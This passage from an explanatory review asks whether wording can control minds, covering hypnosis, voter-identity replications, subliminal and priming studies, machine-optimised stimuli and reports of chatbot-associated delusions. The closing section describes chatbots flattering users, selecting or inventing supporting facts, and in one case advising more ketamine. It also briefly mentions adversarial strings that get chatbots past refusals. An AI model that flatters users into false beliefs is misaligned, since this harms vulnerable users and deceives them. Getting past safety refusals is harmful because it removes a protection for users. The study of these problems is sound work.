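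Martin Orne and Frederick Evans tested that conclusion in 1965. They asked people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of strong acid with bare fingers, and throw the acid in an assistant's face. Hidden precautions protected everyone. For instance, a sheet of glass kept the participants from reaching the snake, and the researchers replaced the acid with a harmless liquid before anyone threw it. Five of the six hypnotised people did all three.

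Orne and Evans also recruited six people who were not susceptible to hypnosis and asked them to convince the hypnotist that they were hypnotized. He did not know which participants were pretending, so he put the same pressure on both groups. All six pretenders carried out the same acts.

The pretenders are the right comparison because they differed from the hypnotised people in little except the hypnosis. Ordinary people who refuse to touch a snake have not been told to act hypnotised, and the experimenter may not expect them to obey or press them as hard. Comparing them with hypnotised people therefore mixes the effects of hypnosis and of these expectations. Since fully awake people did everything the hypnotised people did, the hypnotised people's obedience is not evidence that hypnosis has a special power.

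Participants explained afterwards that they had assumed the researchers would not let anyone get hurt. They were right, and that trust is enough to explain their behaviour. People will do a great deal for someone who appears to be in charge of a scientific study. Two years earlier, Stanley Milgram had reported that 26 of 40 unhypnotised volunteers obeyed orders to give a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks.

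The experiment does not prove that hypnosis can never help to coerce anyone. Every pretender obeyed, so the hypnotised group could not obey more often, even if hypnosis had some extra effect. Detecting that effect would require an act that pretenders refuse and hypnotised people perform. Such an act would be hard to find ethically, because participants can reasonably assume that any act a university allows is safe. Each group also had only six people, so the experiment might have missed a rare person who is unusually easy to control.

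A dishonest hypnotist could still do harm without any special power. A client who wrongly believes that hypnosis makes resistance impossible may not try to resist, and a therapist's authority makes refusing harder. This belief and misplaced trust would be dangerous even if the induction itself did nothing.

### Covert hypnosis

The people in these experiments knew that hypnosis was taking place. Supporters of covert or "conversational" hypnosis claim that a speaker can hypnotise someone without their knowledge during a seemingly ordinary conversation. Many of its methods come from neuro-linguistic programming and from the therapist Milton Erickson, whom Bandler and Grinder had observed. The speaker first builds rapport, then uses vague language, stories with a second meaning, and hidden commands. The listener supposedly acts on these and believes the idea was their own. In 2010 an Australian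 television programme reported on a trainer who taught estate agents to use such methods on house buyers.

Covert hypnosis removes the agreement and expectation that seem to make suggestion effective. The best argument for it comes from Raz's own work. If highly suggestible people can respond to a suggestion without an induction, a formal trance is not essential, and a suggestion dropped into a conversation might also work. But the participants in that study were openly told what to experience and tried to experience it. A house buyer who hears a story about a family settling into a new home has not been asked to do this, and most buyers are not highly suggestible.

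There seems to be no controlled evidence that the method works. Anecdotes about successful sales do not show that it does, because an agent who builds rapport, tells an appealing story and waits until the buyers are tired may sell more houses even if hidden commands have no effect. Fatigue makes it harder to think critically about any claim. Agents also cannot easily learn from experience whether the method works, since they remember the customers who bought and can always explain the others by saying they performed it badly.

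The online experiments used to study AI persuasion would suit this question well. Researchers could give a language model the same facts for every conversation and add hypnotic phrasing to a random half, keeping the length equal. They could also measure participants' suggestibility beforehand. If the phrasing worked as hypnosis does, it should change the views of highly suggestible people most. An equal effect on everyone would suggest that the hypnotic version was just better written.

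## Trigger words and sentences selected by machine

Hidden commands and covert hypnosis are versions of a more general idea, that a particular string of words can affect people out of proportion to its meaning. Most of the wordings proposed have come from psychological theories. More recently, researchers have used computers to search for sentences, pictures or sequences of events that have a chosen effect. The wording that researchers have tested most thoroughly in real life came from a theory, and it differs from the alternative by one point of grammar.

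### "Voting" and "being a voter"

Bryan, Walton and colleagues (2011), in *Motivating voter turnout by invoking the self*, reported that people were more likely to vote after a survey that asked how important it was "to be a voter in the upcoming election" than after one that asked how important it was "to vote". Both surveys had ten questions, and neither gave any reason to vote.

The idea came from research on how people describe themselves. Someone who says "I am a basketball fan" sees their interest as stronger and more lasting than someone who says "I watch basketball a lot". A question about being a voter might therefore lead people to see voting as a chance to be a certain kind of person.

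Bryan and colleagues ran two experiments on turnout. The political scientists Alan Gerber and Gregory Huber, with various co-authors, later ran three more. All five used official records to see who had voted.

| Election | People compared | Turnout after "voting" questions | Reported difference after "being a voter" questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 presidential, California | 88 | 82% | +14 points |
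| 2009 governor, New Jersey | 214 | 79% | +11 points |
| 2014 primaries, three states | 4,468 | 31% | −1 point |
| 2015 governors of three states and mayor of Houston | 3,078 | 44% | −2 points |
| 2016 presidential, seven states | 1,678 | 79% | −3 points |

#### The original experiments

Bryan and colleagues first gave the two surveys to 34 people. Those who read the noun were more interested in registering to vote (4.4 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.4). The experiments in California and New Jersey then measured turnout among people who completed the surveys online the day before the election or early on election morning.

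According to The Stanford Daily's *Study shows identity rhetoric increases voter turnout*, the researchers ranked the differences in turnout among the largest effects of any experiment on recorded turnout. For comparison, one piece of non-partisan mail raises turnout by about 0.5 percentage points, mail that applies strong social pressure by 2.3, and a phone call from a volunteer by 2.9.

But the samples were tiny. The California percentages match 42 of 44 voters in one group and 36 of 44 in the other, so the 14-point difference represents six people. In New Jersey, the margin of error was about 10 points either way, so a difference had to be about that large to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 2 points, an experiment of this size could have produced a significant result only by overstating the effect about fivefold.

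Some readers doubted the result from the start. *Fourteen magic words* (2011), a post on the political science blog The Monkey Cage, suggested that an effect of 10 points was probably an overestimate. One commenter pointed out that 79 to 90 per cent of the New Jersey participants had voted, compared with 47 per cent of registered voters in the state, so people who join survey panels are evidently not typical voters.

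#### A larger test by telephone

Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2016), in *A field experiment shows that subtle linguistic cues might not affect voter behavior*, used the same ten questions with a much larger sample. They drew names at random from the voter rolls in Michigan, Missouri and Tennessee, and a survey company phoned people in the four days before the 2014 primary elections. The callers asked 2,236 people about being a voter and 2,232 about voting. As an active control, they asked another 4,402 people how often they had been to the grocery store. They gave a further 2,229 a short reminder that an election was coming and that many citizens would take part.

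Turnout was 30.1 per cent after the noun and 31.1 per cent after the verb. The 95 per cent interval for the difference ran from about 4 points in favour of the verb to 2 points in favour of the noun, which excluded an effect close to the original result. The short reminder raised turnout by 2.1 points over the grocery questions. The two long surveys raised it by about 1 point on average, which could be due to chance.

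The noun led people to give more positive answers about voting on seven of the ten questions they were asked by phone, so in some sense they had noticed the difference. But it had no detectable effect on whether they voted.

The experiment differed from the original in several ways. The callers read the questions aloud, and they began four days before the vote. In *Psychologically authentic versus inauthentic replication attempts* (2016), Bryan, Walton and Dweck, three of the four original researchers, objected most strongly to the choice of elections. Nearly half of the primaries were uncontested, and fewer than one in ten was competitive enough to attract much public attention. They argued that few people care about being a voter in an election that hardly anyone has noticed.

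This objection is reasonable but fits the earlier evidence poorly. Campaigns to raise turnout usually work better in low-profile elections, because fewer other people are urging the same voters to take part. The original effect was also about as large in the New Jersey election, where turnout was 47 per cent, as in the presidential election, where it was 79 per cent.

#### The argument over the 2015 elections

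Gerber, Huber and Albert Fang repeated the experiment online in 2015, during elections for the governors of Kentucky, Louisiana and Mississippi and the mayor of Houston. They again reported no effect in a 2018 paper. Bryan, Yeager and O'Brien obtained the data and concluded in *Replicator degrees of freedom allow publication of misleading failures to replicate* (2019) that the experiment had succeeded.

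They had two main complaints. Gerber's team had surveyed people until the polls closed, including some who had already voted and others who no longer had time to go. In Houston, 39 per cent of all votes had been cast before the study began. The team had also adjusted the results for 95 variables, many of which overlapped heavily, which can make an estimate depend on a few unusual people. The simplest comparison, using only people surveyed the day before the election, favoured the noun by 5.8 points.

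Choosing one comparison after seeing the data would prove little, so Bryan and colleagues ran every analysis they considered reasonable.

1. They listed the choices that competent researchers might disagree about, such as which days to include and which variables to adjust for.
2. They combined these choices into 270 different analyses and ran them all. The middle estimate was a gain of 3.6 points.
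3. They shuffled the labels "noun" and "verb" at random among the participants, so that any remaining difference was luck, and ran the 270 analyses again.
4. They repeated the shuffling 10,000 times. A middle estimate as large as 3.6 points appeared in 1.5 per cent of the shuffled datasets.

When they included the kinds of choices Gerber's team had made, they had 1,200 analyses in total, and the median estimate fell to 2.9 points. For people surveyed one or two days before the election, it was 4.2 points.

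The reanalysis shows that the published result depended on an unusual set of adjustments, but it is weaker evidence that the noun works. All 1,200 analyses use the same people, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, and the shuffling test counts only results in the predicted direction, which makes significance easier to reach. The restriction to one or two days was also based partly on the data, since the original experiments had surveyed nobody two days ahead. Even the highest of these middle estimates is about a third of the effect that Bryan and colleagues first reported.

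#### The 2016 presidential election

Gerber, Huber and Fang (2020), in *Voting behavior is unaffected by subtle linguistic cues*, addressed most of these objections in a preregistered experiment. They surveyed people online in seven states, including California and New Jersey, on the day before the 2016 presidential election. They confirmed beforehand that everyone was registered to vote, and left out people who had voted by post in the previous election.

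Turnout was 75.9 per cent among the 850 people who read the noun, 78.5 per cent among the 828 who read the verb, and 77.8 per cent among the 541 who answered questions about shopping. The noun group was 2.6 points behind the verb group. The published standard error gives a 95 per cent interval from 6.5 points behind to 1.3 points ahead, which excludes both the noun's original lead of 11 to 14 points and its lead of 3 or 4 points in the reanalysis.

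The results for individual states show that small samples can mislead. In Ohio, the noun group was 10.7 points ahead in a sample of 223 people, nearly the same result as in the original New Jersey study, which had a sample of about the same size. In California the noun group was 9.8 points behind, and in New Jersey the two groups were now level. A researcher who had studied only Ohio could have concluded that the word "voter" was very effective, while one who had studied only California could have concluded that campaigns should never use it.

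Bryan's theory could still be right about a modest effect in close elections. In the three states where forecasters expected a close race, the noun was ahead by 0.8 points, with a margin of error of nearly 6 points. If we combine the results in a way that favours the theory, leaving out the 2014 primaries and using Bryan's figure of 2.9 points for 2015, the average of the other four experiments, weighted by their precision, is about 1.6 points, give or take 2.5. A real gain of that size would be useful to a campaign, but ordinary.

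A 1987 study found that asking people to predict whether they would vote raised turnout by more than 20 percentage points, but *Walking the walk*, a paper on pledges to vote, describes more recent evidence on such predictions as mixed.

#### What the noun would have to do

Even if the noun did raise turnout, it would not take a special mechanism to explain why. "Voter" names a kind of person, and the question would appeal to most people's ordinary wish to be a good citizen. In National Geographic's *The power of nouns*, Bryan said that the noun has to name an identity people want, and that "energy saver" and "environmentalist" did not seem desirable enough. A code that controlled the brain regardless of what a person wanted would not have this limit.

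The size of the effect was surprising. A reminder of good citizenship might plausibly persuade one or two people in a hundred to vote. Because most of the others were going to vote anyway, persuading 11 or 14 would mean persuading more than half of those who would otherwise have stayed at home.

### Subliminal messages

A subliminal message is too brief or too faint for people to notice. In 1957 James Vicary, an American market researcher, claimed that he had flashed the messages "Eat popcorn" and "Drink Coca-Cola" during films at a New Jersey cinema, each for a three-thousandth of a second. He said that popcorn sales had risen by more than half over six weeks, and Coca-Cola sales by 18 per cent. He never published proper data, and in 1962 he admitted to the magazine Advertising Age that he had collected too little data to be meaningful.

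Others could not reproduce the effect. In 1958 a Canadian television channel flashed "Telephone now" 352 times during a programme, and viewers made no more calls than usual. Some viewers who knew there was a hidden message wrote in to say it had made them hungry or thirsty, probably because they had heard about the cinema.

Anthony Greenwald and colleagues found the same power of expectation in 1991, when they tested commercial tapes with hidden messages meant to improve either memory or self-esteem. They swapped the labels on half the tapes and had 237 people listen for about a month. Neither kind of tape had the promised effect, but many people who thought they had a memory tape believed their memory had improved, whichever tape they had heard.

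Laboratory work since then has shown that people can process a word without noticing it. A hidden word can make it slightly easier to classify a related word that follows, but this advantage disappears within about a tenth of a second. In 2006 Johan Karremans and colleagues flashed the name of an iced tea brand for 23 milliseconds. Participants who were thirsty then chose that brand more often than a control group did, but the flashed name had no effect on those who weren't.

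A word flashed too briefly to notice comes closer to a special mechanism than the noun "voter" does, because people cannot inspect or reject a message they never noticed. But the iced-tea experiments were small, with 61 and 105 participants, so the true effect may be much weaker than reported. The hidden name also only brought one drink to mind for people who wanted a drink, as a visible advertisement might. A single flashed word cannot contain an argument, and there is no good evidence that such words can change a political belief or make someone want something new.

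### Words that prime behaviour

Priming means that one experience makes a related response easier. After reading "doctor", people recognise "nurse" slightly faster than "butter". Psychologists have reproduced this many times, and the explanation is ordinary. The two words have related meanings and often appear together.

Social priming is the much bolder claim that words can affect what people do without their knowing it. In a 1996 study, John Bargh and colleagues asked students to make sentences from jumbled words. Half of the students got sets that included words associated with old age, such as "grey", "bingo" and "Florida". Those students then walked down the corridor more slowly than the others on their way out. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 30 participants each time.

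In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues tested whether a few words about old age could slow a young person's walk, which would be a special mechanism. They repeated an earlier study with 120 people, timed them with infrared sensors, and found no effect. In a second experiment, they told some of the people running the sessions to expect slower walking and others to expect faster walking. Participants given the words about old age walked more slowly only when the experimenter expected it, so they may have been picking up on the experimenter's behaviour.

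Bargh attacked this work, according to the psychology blog Replication Index, and the Nobel Prize-winning psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote an open letter about the problem. Kahneman had told readers of his 2011 bestseller that they had no choice but to accept the main findings on priming, but he later changed his mind, as Gelman, Bullock and Sood (2026) recall in *Big if true*. Von Hippel (2022) writes that repeated failures have led some psychologists to question the whole field of social priming.

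Gelman and colleagues also make a theoretical argument against such effects. Researchers have claimed that a small American flag on a survey page moves people towards the Republicans for up to eight months, and that a smiley face flashed for a fraction of a second changes their views on immigration. If dozens of such cues had large effects, they would interfere with one another. The instructions for an experiment on flags might contain a word that cancelled the flag's effect, and results from one laboratory would rarely be replicated in another. People's political views would also be far less stable than they are. This argument makes it unlikely that many powerful triggers exist, though it doesn't rule out small effects or a single large one.

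### Framing

Some effects of wording do hold up. The best-known example is the disease problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. They asked students to imagine an outbreak expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

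The programmes were the same in both versions, but 72 per cent of participants chose the certain option when the text described lives saved, and 22 per cent chose it when the text described deaths. Gelman and colleagues know of no replication that found a difference as large as 50 points, but the smallest difference they have found is still 18 points.

Eighteen points is more than almost any effect in the AI contests, and it seems to come from wording alone. But participants have no earlier opinion about an imaginary disease, as they would about immigration or taxes, and have only the text to go on. They have probably also never thought about whether a guaranteed rescue is better than a gamble.

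The two versions may not mean quite the same thing to readers. In ordinary speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will, which leaves hope for the rest, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. In 2014 David Mandel found that the difference in people's choices disappeared when he added the word "exactly". Other researchers have found a difference even after removing this ambiguity, so the ambiguity is not the whole explanation. People also dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, and describing the outcome as deaths draws attention to the loss.

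Both explanations involve people who understand the words and respond to their meaning. The same is true of a survey result that Gelman and colleagues cite. Support for allowing gay people to serve in the American military was 10 points higher when the question used "gay" rather than "homosexual". "Homosexual" was more often an insult at the time, so respondents could reasonably have taken it as a sign of what the questioner thought. A framing effect can be unfair or make people inconsistent without needing a special mechanism.

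### Questions that alter memory

In 1974 Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer found that the wording of a question can also change what people say they remember. They showed 45 students short films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going when they "hit" each other, replacing "hit" for some students with "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted". The average estimate was about 41 miles per hour with "smashed" and 32 with "contacted".

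Those students might only have been unsure of the speed and taken a hint from the verb. In a second experiment, Loftus and Palmer therefore asked 150 students about a single accident. A week later, they asked the same students whether they had seen any broken glass, though there was none in the film.

| Question a week earlier | Students who remembered broken glass |
|---|---|
| How fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other | 16 of 50 |
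| How fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other | 7 of 50 |
| No question about speed | 6 of 50 |

The verb "smashed" more than doubled the number of false memories, but two thirds of the students who heard it still correctly said there had been no glass. The word's ordinary meaning can explain the result, since "smashed" implies a violent crash, and violent crashes break glass. The students had no reason to think the questioner was misinforming them. When they later tried to remember the film, they seem to have combined what they had seen with what the question had implied.

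This is still a way of influencing people without their noticing, and a dishonest interviewer could use it on a witness. Like the hypnotic suggestions about night-time noises, it relies on misplaced trust and an uncertain memory. A verb can add a plausible detail to a half-remembered film, which is very different from making someone remember an accident they know they never saw.

### Sentences chosen for their effect on the brain

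A machine can search through far more wordings than a psychologist can, including ones that no theory would suggest. Greta Tuckute and colleagues used this approach in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024) to control activity in the brain's language areas. These regions, mostly in the left half of the brain, become more active when people read or listen to speech.

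1. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in a scanner that measures changes in blood oxygen, an indirect sign of brain activity.
2. The researchers put the same sentences through GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, which turns each sentence into a long list of numbers.
3. They fitted a statistical model that used these numbers to predict how strongly the language areas would respond to each sentence. It was moderately accurate for sentences it had not seen.
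4. They used it to search about 1.8 million other sentences and chose 250 that should produce a very strong response and 250 that should produce a very weak one.
5. Three new people read the chosen sentences in the scanner.

The predictions were right on average. The first set produced nearly twice the response of ordinary sentences, and the second set produced very little response. The sentences worked on people whose brain data the researchers had not used to build the model. Neurolinguistic hacking requires the same words to have a predictable effect on different brains, and this result shows that they do for at least one kind of effect.

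One sentence that strongly activated the language areas was "Buy sell signals remains a particular", and one that barely activated them was "We were sitting on the couch". Strong responses came mostly from surprising sentences with odd grammar or an unclear meaning, as long as they looked enough like language for readers to try to make sense of them. The language areas apparently worked harder when sentences were harder to understand.

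The scanner measures how much the language areas respond to a sentence, not whether the reader believes it. Readers of the sentence about buy and sell signals did not come to believe anything about the stock market, and it is not clear what they could have believed. A true sentence and its false opposite, such as "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is unsafe", might produce almost the same response but have very different consequences for someone about to cross.

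A persuader who chose the sentences that most activate the brain's language areas would probably do worse than one who wrote clearly. People tend to believe statements more when they are easy to process, which is one reason repetition makes a claim seem truer. To use the method for persuasion, researchers would have to predict changes in belief instead of brain activity. They could measure those changes with a rating scale and wouldn't need a scanner.

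### Steering choices in simple games

Amir Dezfouli, Richard Nock and Peter Dayan did optimise for behaviour, though without language. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (2020), they first trained a neural network on records of people playing simple games until it could predict their choices. They then used the network to simulate players and trained a second program, the adversary, to influence them. The adversary could train on as many simulated games as it needed before the researchers tested it on real people.

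In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and some choices earned a reward. The adversary placed the rewards to steer players towards a target square, but it had to give both squares the same number of rewards over the game. Real players chose the target square about 70 per cent of the time.

The adversary succeeded mainly through timing. It could place a reward on its own square when the player was likely to choose that square, and use up the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it. Both squares had the same total rewards, but the player found more of them on the adversary's square. In a second game, people had to press a key for some symbols and hold back for others. By choosing the order of the symbols, the adversary raised the number of mistakes by about a quarter.

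These players were learning sensibly from misleading evidence, since anyone who has found more rewards on the left has reason to keep choosing the left. But the experiment shows that a program can find an effective strategy that a human designer might not think of, and that a rule of equal treatment may not prevent the program from using it. A news service that showed readers equal numbers of stories for and against a policy could similarly influence them by choosing when to show each story.

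Applying the method to conversation would be much harder. The game had two possible choices per turn, immediate feedback and no outside information. In a conversation, the person being persuaded can say almost anything, may already have an opinion, and can ask a friend afterwards. A simulation of that person would have to predict all this well enough for a strategy learned on it to work on the real person.

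### Altered images

The best evidence that people share a machine's odd weaknesses comes from pictures. A computer-vision program can mistake a vase for a cat after someone changes the picture's pixels too slightly for a person to notice. In 2018 Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues found that similar changes could also lead people to make more mistakes when they saw a picture for less than a tenth of a second.

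In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues then gave people as long as they wanted to compare two versions of one picture, such as a vase, and say which looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one version to make a program classify it as a cat and the other to make the program classify it as something else. Participants chose the "cat" version slightly but reliably more often than chance, even when the changes were very small.

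The experiment forced people to choose between two pictures that looked almost identical, which can reveal a tendency too weak to matter in everyday life. The same alteration that makes a program confidently misidentify a picture only biases a person's guess, and nobody in the experiment mistook a vase for a cat. The alteration may also add faint cat-like texture, in which case people are responding to something that is actually in the picture.

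### Text selected by human responses

A more direct way to test machine search is to generate many texts, measure how people respond to each, and keep the ones that work. The levers study used a reward model to do something similar for political conversations, with modest gains. Researchers can use far more data in advertising, where every click measures a response.

For *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Daniel Jiang and colleagues at Meta used past advertisements to train a program that predicts which of two texts will attract more clicks. They then trained a language model to write texts that the program rated highly. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, they offered this model to some and an earlier model that imitated good advertisements to others.

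The click rate was 6.7 per cent higher with the new model. If 30 people in 1,000 had clicked before, 32 would now. That increase is worth a great deal of money to a company of Meta's size, but it is what one would expect from better copywriting. It is unclear how much of it came from phrasing, because the new texts may have mentioned different features of a product. People who clicked also did not necessarily buy anything or change their minds.

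News headlines give a similar result. The website Upworthy used to show visitors different headlines for the same story at random to see which attracted the most clicks. In 2023, Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of these headlines and found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3 per cent. Readers often learn from negative words that something bad has happened, which is a good reason to be curious.

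Such tests would easily have found a powerful trigger phrase. Suppose people's responses on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20 points. To have a good chance of detecting a 1-point difference between two wordings, researchers need about 6,300 people for each wording, but for a 20-point difference they need only 16. Companies have compared enormous numbers of advertisements and headlines, so a common phrase with such a large effect on readers should have become obvious long ago.

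These tests only covered text that a person or a language model would normally write, so they are weak evidence about strange strings that nobody has tried. In 2023, Andy Zou and colleagues found strings of apparent gibberish that get chatbots to answer requests they would otherwise refuse. But the researchers could look inside a model, calculate which change to the text would help most, and test it on an identical copy thousands of times.

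Nobody can do this with a person. The nearest substitute is a program that predicts how people will respond, but it is reliable only for text similar to what people have already responded to. As a search moves towards stranger strings, it becomes more likely to find one that the program wrongly predicts will work, when it would only puzzle a reader.

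## Long conversations and delusional beliefs

Some people have lost touch with reality after talking to a chatbot for days or weeks, in cases that news reports call "AI psychosis". No search has yet found a sentence that overrides a listener's judgement, but if the conversations alone caused them, these cases would be the best evidence so far that language can unsettle a healthy mind.

"AI psychosis" is not a medical diagnosis, and the name may mislead. A delusion is a fixed belief that someone keeps despite evidence against it. Psychosis is broader and often includes hallucinations or disorganised thinking. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) notes that the reported cases typically involve delusions without these other symptoms, so some prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

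The chatbots in these cases had not been told to persuade anyone, unlike those that promoted conspiracy theories in the experiments described above. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users, is usually suspected as the cause. It arises in training because developers use people's ratings to shape their models, and people tend to rate answers higher when they find them agreeable.

### How agreement could strengthen a delusion

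Researchers describe the process as a loop:

1. The user mentions a belief or suspicion, perhaps tentatively.
2. The model agrees, and adds reasons, details or praise.
3. The user becomes more confident and returns with a stronger version of the belief, which the model then accepts as its starting point.
4. The user spends more time with the chatbot and less with people who might disagree.
5. Fewer objections reach the user, and the loop repeats.

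Suppose a man suspects that a colleague's email about parking contains a hidden warning. A friend would probably laugh, or ask whether he was getting enough sleep. A sycophantic chatbot might call him perceptive and suggest what the warning could mean, and the next day he might ask it who else is involved.

*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, describes an "amplification spiral" proposed by Augustin and colleagues. In this spiral, the chatbot fails to correct the user's delusion and also helps to build it by elaborating on it in the user's own language.

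In the spoken experiment on feminism described earlier, sycophancy was not associated with changes of opinion. This is consistent with the loop, because people can become surer of a belief they already hold without changing sides. One conversation may also be too short for the loop's later steps to matter.

### A mathematical model of the loop

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested whether the loop requires the user to think badly. Their simulated user follows Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to revise a belief in the light of evidence. In each round:

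1. The user voices an opinion for or against a claim. A user who is 70 per cent confident in the claim speaks for it 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot privately looks up two facts that bear on the claim.
3. An impartial chatbot reports one of them at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to make something up.
4. The user revises the belief as if the chatbot were impartial.

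As an example, take a man who wonders whether he has discovered an important mathematical formula. He has not, but he starts at 50 per cent. In the model, three fifths of the facts about a false claim count against it and two fifths seem to support it. For a true claim, the proportions are reversed. A supportive fact is therefore one and a half times as likely if the formula is right, and Bayes' rule tells him to multiply his odds by that ratio:

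*new odds = old odds × (3/5 ÷ 2/5) = old odds × 1.5*

A fact against the formula divides the odds by 1.5, so his confidence depends on how many more supportive replies than unsupportive ones he has received.

| Supportive replies minus unsupportive ones | Odds that the formula is right | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
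| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99% |

An impartial chatbot would give the user a supportive fact only 40 per cent of the time, so he would gradually learn the truth. A chatbot that can invent facts always supports whatever he has just said, and after 12 such replies he goes from uncertain to nearly certain.

#### Selecting true facts

The loop can also work without lies. Suppose the chatbot may report only true facts but always chooses the more agreeable of the two. When the man says his formula is right, the chatbot has no supporting fact to offer only if both count against him, which happens 3/5 × 3/5 = 36 per cent of the time. The other 64 per cent of replies support a false claim with a true fact. When he voices doubt, the chatbot chooses a fact against the formula if there is one, so only 16 per cent of its replies support it.

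These figures imply a tipping point at about 71 per cent confidence. Below it, he voices enough doubt for the replies to lead him back to the truth on average. Above it, the average reply makes him more confident in the formula. Three supportive replies at the start are enough to push him above it. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements suggesting that leading models are sycophantic in 50 to 70 per cent of responses. If the chatbot flattered him in 60 per cent of its replies and was otherwise impartial, the tipping point would be about 85 per cent.

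#### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy, and counted how often the user became at least 99 per cent confident in the false claim. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often when a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and in half the conversations when all of them were. A chatbot that made things up at random, without regard to the user's opinion, did less damage.

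Restricting the chatbot to true facts reduced these spirals but did not eliminate them. Warning users about sycophancy also helped, most of all when the chatbot was obviously sycophantic. For warned users, a chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous than one that made up false ones, probably because selection is harder to detect.

The model shows that the loop is possible, but not that it explains the real cases. The user in the model gets information only from the chatbot. If he also heard one randomly chosen fact from another source for every reply from the always-flattering chatbot, the tipping point would rise from 71 to 92 per cent. Outside contact therefore makes a large difference, even in a model that leaves out emotions and loneliness.

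The model also treats every reply as new evidence. Real chatbots often repeat the user's own idea in better prose, which a perfectly rational person would not count as evidence. The model does not explain why so few people seem to develop delusions when sycophancy is so common. Differences between users probably explain this, but the model leaves them out.

### Documented cases

The Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by chatbots, has collected almost 300 cases, according to Chandra and colleagues. They also cite press reports that link serious cases to at least 14 deaths. One survivor, Eugene Torres, was an accountant with no history of mental illness. He began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed that he was trapped in a false universe. He cut ties with his family and, on the chatbot's advice, took more ketamine, a drug that can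 itself distort a person's sense of reality. Another man, Allan Brooks, became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both men came to suspect that the chatbot was flattering them, but their delusions kept growing.

Press accounts like these rarely include a full medical history. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) is based on both the medical records and the chat logs of a 26-year-old woman treated in San Francisco. She worked in medicine, understood how language models function, and had never had psychosis or mania. After 36 hours without sleep, she began asking GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself.

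The chatbot first warned her that it could not replace her brother. As she pressed it through another sleepless night, it listed traces he had left online and told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging. It also told her, "You're not crazy." Hours later she entered a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him. Her delusions disappeared with medication, and she went home after a week.

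The logs show that the chatbot encouraged the delusion, but she might have become ill without that encouragement. She also had a mood disorder, took a prescription stimulant, had barely slept, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Three months later she became ill again, after stopping her antipsychotic, restarting the stimulant and losing sleep while travelling. She was still using a chatbot, but had moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues note that the second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which suggests that her other risk factors may have been enough to cause them.

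Other case reports also describe several possible causes. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted his doctors. They attribute the episode itself to drugs. A chatbot can thus make an illness harder to treat even if it did not cause it.

### Patients in two health systems

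Case reports cannot show how common the problem is, because nobody publishes a report on a patient who used a chatbot without incident. Two studies instead searched the records of whole psychiatric services.

The first study covered nearly 54,000 patients in the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, chatbot use seemed to have harmed the mental health of 38 of them, or about 1 in 1,400. Delusions were the most common problem, affecting 11 patients. Some patients also used chatbots in ways that might help, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

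In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes written between December 2022 and April 2026 on 215,712 mental health patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, or about 1 in 7,700.

| How the chatbot was involved | Patients |
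|---|---|
| It worsened symptoms that already existed | 18 |
| It became the subject of the delusion | 6 |
| It set off symptoms in someone previously healthy | 3 |
| None of these | 1 |

These numbers are probably too low, because clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and the searches could find only what someone had written down. Both rates also count many people who had never had psychosis or used a chatbot, so neither measures the risk to a person who talks to a chatbot every day.

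Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients, 17 were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with only 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used chatbots harmlessly. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early stages of the illness may be especially vulnerable. That is plausible, but doctors also tend to ask more about recent events when someone first becomes psychotic. A first episode also does not imply good mental health beforehand. Of the 28 patients, 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

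### OpenAI's estimate

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* calculates that this is about 560,000 of ChatGPT's reported 800 million weekly users. OpenAI also estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or about 1.2 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

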